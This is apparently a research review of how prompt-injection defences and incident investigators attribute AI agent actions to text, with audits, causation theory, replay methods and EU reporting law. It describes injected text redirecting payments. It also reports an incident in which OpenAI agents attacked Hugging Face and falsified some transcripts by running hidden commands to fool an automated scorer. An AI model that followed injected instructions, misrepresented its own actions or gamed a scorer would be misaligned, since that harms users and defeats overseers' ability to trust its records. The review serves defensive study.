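| Scoring model | Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | Average change | Unauthorised action compared with the authorised tool version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 of 24 | −1.18 | −0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 of 24 | −1.01 | −0.46 |

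The score contains information about attacks, because the unauthorised action scored worse on average. But a harmless change, getting a value from a tool, moved the score about twice as far. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases under Llama but only 14 of 24 under Gemma.

A made-up example shows how the formula can produce this pattern. Suppose the transfer call has 30 tokens, including a ten-digit account number, and is almost certain in the full context. With neither a user request nor an instruction in the outside text, the model starts such a transfer once in 10,000 times, which lowers the log-probability by 9.2. If the model has to guess the account number, its chance of being right is one in ten billion, which lowers the log-probability by 23.0.

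| Version | Drop without the request | Drop without the outside text | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies Alice's number | 32.2 | 0 | +1.07 |
| Tool supplies Alice's number | 9.2 | 23.0 | −0.46 |
| Injected text supplies Mallory's number and tells the agent to pay | 0 | 23.0 | −0.77 |

Moving Alice's number to the tool changes the score by 1.53, while switching to the attack changes it by only another 0.31. Log-probability heavily credits whatever supplies a hard-to-guess string, even if someone else made the decision. Ahad and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since the value that changed source accounted for 99.7% of the shift under Llama and 96.4% under Gemma. Scoring only the tool's name would avoid the problem but would miss an attack that changes only the recipient.

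With τ = 0, the harmless change turned an allowed action into a flagged one in 20 of the 24 cases under Llama and 18 under Gemma. Choosing another threshold doesn't solve this, because one that flagged no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions under Llama and 18 under Gemma.

The same pattern appeared in AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The user's request provided most of the support for 75% of the privileged actions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but for only 17% when the agent had to look it up. These percentages are imprecise because they come from fewer than 29 actions in total, and they don't show how often real users leave such details to tools.

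Ahad and colleagues constructed the cases in the controlled test and chose which actions to score, so the results aren't error rates for agents in use. They also had to rebuild CausalArmor's score from the published description because its code wasn't available. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their version completed 51.5% of harmless AgentDojo tasks and let 3.4% of attacks succeed, compared with 56.3% and about 0.5% in Kim and colleagues' tests. Differences between the rebuilt version and the original may therefore affect the exact numbers. They are less likely to affect the direction of the shift, which follows from how leave-one-out treats a value that is hard to guess.

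### AttriGuard on the same cases

Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard itself 240 times on the authorised actions and 240 times on the unauthorised ones, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request.

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the rerun matched exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the language-model judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
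| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

Of the actions it saw, the judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it, because the agent proposed exactly the same call after the rewriting. This may be because a rewritten instruction still includes the attacker's preferred recipient as a fact, which the agent then uses, but the audit doesn't establish this.

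AttriGuard blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones by 10.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36.3 points in that direction to 14.6 points in the other, so the totals don't establish that it tends to do so. The 240 runs were repetitions of only 24 cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than 240 separate cases would. The 47.1% figure is also not a false-alarm rate for ordinary use, because Ahad and colleagues report that AttriGuard allowed every harmless run they tested.

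### What the defences' authors can answer

When CausalArmor flags a tool result, it has a model clean the result instead of blocking the agent's action. That model sees the user's request, so it should keep Alice's account number, and the agent can then make the same transfer. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version started cleaning in 18 and took about 2.4 seconds each time. False flags therefore slow the agent down, but the check doesn't show that they made tasks fail. The same score would do much more harm in a system that blocked every flagged action.

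AttriGuard gives a different reply, which is that the defence is designed to allow cases like Alice's. The rewritten text should still contain her account number, so the defence should still allow the transfer. Live tests by Ahad and colleagues also support the defence. They ran 14 tasks five times each with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. AttriGuard reduced the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. The user's intended outcome occurred in 67.1% of runs with the defence and 54.3% without it, though the interval for this difference includes zero.

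In these runs, the agent failed to do what the user wanted in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, but succeeded in 12 of the 13 cases where it blocked an unauthorised one.

He and colleagues accept that attribution has limited use when the user lets outside text determine the agent's actions. If the user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task without writing anything that looks like an attack. They excluded such cases from their tests. The landlord example comes close to this, because the user told the agent to follow the instructions in the file, so even the correct response, increasing the rent payment, depends on outside text.

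*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists two limitations of AttriGuard: heavy delegation, and false alarms in long tasks that use many tools. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) illustrates the first with an independent test in which an agent chooses between software packages. AttriGuard stopped 5.3% of 131 attacks and disturbed 6.9% of 348 harmless comparisons. The paper presents these results as calibration rather than a ranking of defences, because AttriGuard enforces a different rule from the one the paper studies. The agent also relies on outside descriptions to choose a package, so a misleading claim may affect its choice without giving it an instruction.

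AgentWatcher, from the group that developed TracLLM, instead uses attribution only to find influential text and leaves the decision to a model that applies explicit rules. In the audit, when the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones. The rules helped in the first case, but in the second AgentWatcher reacted to the conflict even when the agent did what the user wanted.

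### Recording what the user allowed

Ahad and colleagues recommend checking whether an action is permitted separately from what influenced it. A record that allows a payment to Alice would permit the transfer whether her account number came from the user or a tool, and would block a transfer to Mallory regardless of what text led to it. The record has to specify the recipient as well as the tool, because both transfers use the same tool.

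Such checks work only as well as the permissions they enforce. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against explicit grants. When the grants allowed only what the task needed, none of 45 attacks succeeded and the system blocked no harmless actions. Adding one external destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through. According to *SoK*, the guarantees of Progent, another permission system, also weaken when a task is ambiguous or someone wrongly approves wider access.

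Strictly separating planning from outside text can also make an agent less useful. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before reading any outside text. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini, CaMeL stopped every standard attack, but the agent completed only 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 58% with no defense and 67% with AttriGuard.

A permission record also has to connect Alice's name to the right account. If an attacker changes the number in the banking tool's result, the agent may send money to Mallory under a permission that names Alice. Attribution doesn't catch this either, because the altered number plays the same role in the transfer as the real one would. Attribution can't verify whether delegated content is authentic, as He and colleagues note. The system needs a trusted source for the number, such as a list of payees the user has already approved.

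Attribution can still help with actions that the record allows. For example, permission to email a colleague doesn't specify what the email may contain. If a web page largely determined the contents, a high score for that page could be a reason to show the user the draft before sending it. Kim and colleagues recommend user confirmation for high-risk actions, and He and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to blocking the calls that AttriGuard flags.

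## What can attribution prove about blame after an incident?

Suppose the board in the Tuesday example moves its meeting from Tuesday to Monday, but nobody updates the documents. The context still contains A, the planted line telling the model to answer "Tuesday", and B and C, the two outdated notes that together imply Tuesday. A director asks the assistant which day the meeting is, arrives on Tuesday and misses a vote.

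Investigators would want to know which text affected the answer, who is answerable for the missed vote, and whether the assistant should have ignored the planted line. Removing text and rerunning the model helps answer only the first question. Who is answerable depends on facts outside the prompt, such as what the attacker intended and whose job it was to update the notes. Whether the assistant should have ignored the line depends on what protection its developer could reasonably have built.

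### Leave-one-out as a legal test

Courts commonly begin with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Leave-one-out (LOO) applies the same test to text.

Like LOO, the but-for test fails when causes are redundant. In a standard legal example, two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. In the Tuesday example, the attacker can likewise say that the model would have given the same wrong answer without the planted line, because B and C would have led to it.

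The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it. A passes because it is enough alone. B and C pass because they are enough together and neither is enough alone. A sentence about the car park fails because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

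If v is always 0 or 1 and adding text never makes the output disappear, a segment passes the NESS test exactly when its Shapley value is positive. The two methods then identify the same causes, but the NESS test doesn't rank them.

### Actual causation

The NESS test is harder to apply when one route to an outcome cuts off another. Suppose the model followed the planted line and never worked out the day from the dinner. B and C would have been enough to produce the same answer, but it seems wrong to say they caused this one.

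Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases by describing a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on the event under some permitted change to the circumstances. A change is permitted only if the outcome still occurs when the event is left in place.

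If the only variables are A, B, C and the answer, all three segments are causes, because the answer depends on A when B is deleted and on each of B and C when A is deleted. But an analyst can add a variable for whether the model deduced the day from the notes, and an equation under which it does so only when it has no instruction to follow. The model made no such deduction in the actual run. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, only A is a cause, because deleting A removes the answer while B and C have no effect on it.

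The result therefore depends on which variables and equations the analyst chooses. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that this makes judgements of actual causation subjective. The choice matters a great deal for a language model because deleting segments can't show whether the model made the deduction.

The definition has also changed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets the variation hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Under this rule, no single segment is a cause in the version without the deduction. The causes are the pairs A with B and A with C, which are also the smallest sets whose deletion changes the answer.

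### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

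In the Tuesday example, one deletion is enough to make any of the three segments decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

| Measure | A | B | C | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test (LOO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Deleting this segment alone leaves the answer unchanged |
| NESS test | cause | cause | cause | The segment is a needed part of a set that is enough |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | One other deletion would make the segment decisive |
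| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | The segment's average effect over all orders of arrival |

Responsibility depends only on the nearest situation in which a segment is decisive, whereas the Shapley value averages over all situations. A has a higher Shapley value because it is decisive in more situations. The responsibilities add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole.

None of these numbers measures fault. Suppose A is an honest calendar entry that someone forgot to update, and B and C are false sentences planted by an attacker. The fault then moves from the author of A to the author of B and C, but every number in the table stays the same because each depends only on v.

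Repetition is also a problem because it lowers each segment's responsibility without making the attacker any less at fault. If the attacker plants the line five times, five other segments must be deleted before any one copy or note becomes decisive, so the responsibility of each copy and each note falls to 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person knew. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible. Suppose the attacker thought it equally likely that the context would contain both notes or neither. A's responsibility is 1/2 with the notes and 1 without them, so the attacker's degree of blame for the answer is 3/4. The employee who wrote B knew about C and had no reason to suspect a planted line, so they expected B to be decisive, and their degree of blame is 1.

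The honest employee gets a higher number than the attacker because the measure accounts for knowledge of likely effects, but not for whether the person did anything wrong. A refinement that Halpern (2014) reviews in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives more weight to departures from what is normal. Treating planted instructions as abnormal could then rank the attacker first, but that ranking would come from the analyst's view of how people should behave, not from the deletions.

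### Should the system have resisted?

Deleting text while leaving the system unchanged can't show what the system contributed. An investigator can do the reverse by keeping the text and changing the system. In this invented example, the developer could have installed a filter for planted instructions, and the table shows how often an agent makes a harmful payment:

| | Planted text present | Planted text absent |
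|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 1% |
| Filter | 2% | 1% |

Deleting the attacker's text prevents nearly all the harmful payments, and so does adding the filter. The text and the missing filter therefore both pass the but-for test, and an investigator who varied only one would find only one cause.

For this reason, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend looking for several kinds of cause: system factors (such as training data and the code that connects the model to its tools), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). A successful prompt injection can involve all three.

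Even if the filter would have worked, whether the developer should have had one depends on its cost, how many legitimate actions it would have blocked, and whether the developer could have foreseen the attack. Heavy dependence on outside text also doesn't show that an action was wrong, since Ahad and colleagues found the same dependence in actions that the user had authorised.

### Changing one message in a long run

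Many incidents involve an agent that takes dozens of steps. An investigator who changes one early message can either keep the later steps as they were and measure the effect on the final action, or let the agent continue from the changed message and see what it does.

The results can differ widely, as the landlord example from the previous section shows. With the agent's later reasoning left in place, deleting the injected notice lowered the probability of the payment only from 0.90 to 0.85. Suppose the investigator instead restarts the agent just after it reads the file, 100 times with the notice and 100 times without it, and the agent makes the payment in 60 of the runs with the notice and none of the runs without it. The notice's measured effect is then 0.05 when the later reasoning is fixed and 0.60 when the agent generates it again.

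Statisticians call these a direct effect and a total effect. The direct effect shows what supported the payment at the moment the agent made it. The total effect shows how much the notice raised the chance of a payment, which is closer to what a but-for test requires. Both require keeping the text before the changed message the same. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that comparing the same message in different conversations mixes the message's effect with the effects of those conversations.

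Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured effects of this kind for a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. For 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue from there. They checked whether the answer got worse, whether the next search found less evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. They compared the combined result with how much the document helped a model that saw only that document and the question.

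Across 23,322 cases, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03, so a document's usefulness on its own barely predicted its effect on the run. In one case, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named her as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party, and the agent needed her name for its next search. About 36% of the documents helped the run but didn't help the model that read them alone. Some of that share may be due to chance. To keep the reruns comparable, the researchers relied on a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable token, but later experiments show that reruns can still differ at this setting.

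### Separating a step's effect from chance

An agent can behave differently each time it continues, and this randomness can make an irrelevant step look important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated four-step run. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values, and the other two steps don't affect it. In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the tool call both returned 1, so the outcome was 1.

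Mahale draws one step again at random and calculates the average change in the outcome:

| Step drawn again | Later steps fixed | Agent continues with new randomness | Agent continues with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step after the retrieval | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

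Rerunning the later steps with new random numbers makes the early irrelevant step look as important as the retrieval, because the retrieval comes after it and gets a new random value too. Reusing the original random numbers in those steps removes this false effect.

But even then, a score of zero doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. With the same random number, it would reverse any other retrieved value too, so one of the two steps always has the value 1 and the other 0, and the outcome is always 0.5. The retrieval then scores zero, although it has a direct effect of 0.25 in one direction or the other.

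*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes a different approach to the same problem, with an open-source tool that resamples a step many times, lets the agent continue each time, and estimates how much the rate of bad outcomes changes. The tool then identifies the last step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, after which new decisions no longer prevent the bad outcome.

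When Mahale applied this rule to 60 simulated runs, it identified the tool call every time. With the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. He considers both answers defensible. The rule finds where the outcome became fixed, and the other method finds the step whose own result made the difference. Anyone who reports "the step that caused the failure" therefore has to say which they mean.

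Shah's tool can also compute Shapley values for steps by keeping some steps fixed and resampling the others. In a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong together, it assigned those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. These estimates are close to correct, but Shah tested the method only on simulations with a known answer. His demonstrations also use imitation tools, and an investigator can't repeat a real action, such as sending a payment, a hundred times.

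### Why one rerun is not enough

If an agent makes a harmful payment in 10% of runs, five reruns have a 59% chance of containing no such payment even when nothing has changed. An investigator who deleted a message before those five reruns might wrongly conclude that the message had caused the payment. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 2% rate takes well over a hundred runs with the message and as many without it.

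The same problem affects *CausalFlow* (2026), which counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several proposed replacements makes the run succeed. Even if the replacements do nothing, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time from that point has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid this by comparing each proposed fix with a placebo, the agent's original action. They ask a model to find the mistake in a failed run and propose one replacement action. They restore the simulated office in which the agent worked, carry out the replacement and let the agent continue five times. They then repeat this with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the replacements proposed by the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the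 success rate by 51 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a step whose replacement repairs a run is not necessarily the earliest cause of the failure. If an agent misreads an invoice at step 3 and pays it at step 40, replacing the payment with a second look at the invoice might repair the run, although the misreading came first.

Many studies skip the reruns and compare a model's diagnosis with a label that someone assigned after reading the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that a good score on such a test can mean little. On two sets of customer-service tasks, a rule that always blames the last step had accuracies of 0.88 and 0.96. But a strong model's repairs raised the success rate by 17 points less when Canale and Soulis made it intervene at the last step than when they let it choose the step.

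### Can anyone recreate the original run?

A log records what the agent did, but not what it would have done if something had been changed. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied runs of coding agents partway through, switched to a different model and let it continue. After an early switch, the new run matched only 3–8% of the original run's remaining actions before diverging. An investigator therefore can't replace the model involved in an incident with a newer one and expect the same run.

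Gonuguntla also had each model continue its own runs at a temperature of 0. One model diverged from its original run in more than 90% of cases, and the other in about half. None of these 359 continuations changed whether the agent solved the task, but nearly all the runs failed, so this is weak evidence that outcomes are stable.

Part of the reason is that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change the calculations. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt produced 80 different responses in 1,000 attempts at temperature 0. Software that removes the effect of batching reduced the 80 responses to one, but a different graphics chip or software version can still change the result.

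The agent's environment also has to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions, without a language model. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original.

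Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames an agent's history to rerun the agent from a saved state and report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original. In their test the differences never changed the final grade, so an imperfect copy may still be good enough for some purposes. An investigator who only needs to compare rates of harm can tolerate differences between single runs, as long as the restored state gives the same rates as the original.

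### The evidence an investigator needs

Most of this evidence disappears unless someone saves it during the run. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and make them available to investigators along with access to the system. For attribution, the main items are:

| Evidence | Why the investigator needs it |
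|---|---|
| The exact context at every step, including hidden instructions and any summaries of earlier text | Deleting a segment means little if the rest of the prompt differs from the original |
| The model version, sampling settings and serving software | A newer model or another setup may behave differently |
| Every tool result, and the state of files, accounts and random numbers | The agent can't continue from a past step without them |
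| The code that builds prompts and carries out actions | It determines what the model saw and what its output did |
| Logs that the agent couldn't alter | The transcript may not show what actually happened |

The investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, shows how much of this information outsiders can get. In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could inspect about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

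OpenAI also gave the investigators free credits for running models, of which they used about $400,000 worth, and let them send requests at an unusually high rate. This access made experiments possible, but it doesn't show that they could rerun the models involved, including an unreleased internal one, from the states the agents had reached. The material was too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

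About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were false in places, because agents had found a way to run a different command from the one the transcript showed. The investigators saw this only on a small scale. Redwood Research, which published the same report on its website, adds that the agents' stated aim was always to fool an automated scorer, not people. Whatever the aim, anyone who reruns such a transcript for attribution will run the wrong command. Comparing the transcript with records kept by the servers that received the commands could reveal the mismatch.

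METR had asked for broader access soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. As The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent investigators to be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- see complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
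- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to measure their influence. Analyzing the prompt cannot replace this, because a prompt can trigger a tendency the model acquired in training.

### What the law requires about causal links

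Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so a company doesn't have to finish an attribution study before reporting.

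The required link is between the AI system and the harm, not between a piece of text and the system's output. If an agent sent a harmful payment, the payment record may be enough to establish that link without any removal test. Attribution becomes useful afterwards, when the provider has to investigate the incident. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

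Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. For infrastructure and deaths, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

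The European Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed other duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logging and technical documentation. For uses such as credit scoring, these now start on 2 December 2027. Mahale points out that providers' duty to investigate the causes of serious incidents therefore starts about sixteen months before their duty to keep the records they need to do so.

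Even the starting date of Article 73 may be open to dispute in some cases. According to Mahale, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, the first of which sets the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that until those rules apply, its system doesn't count as high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't cover it.
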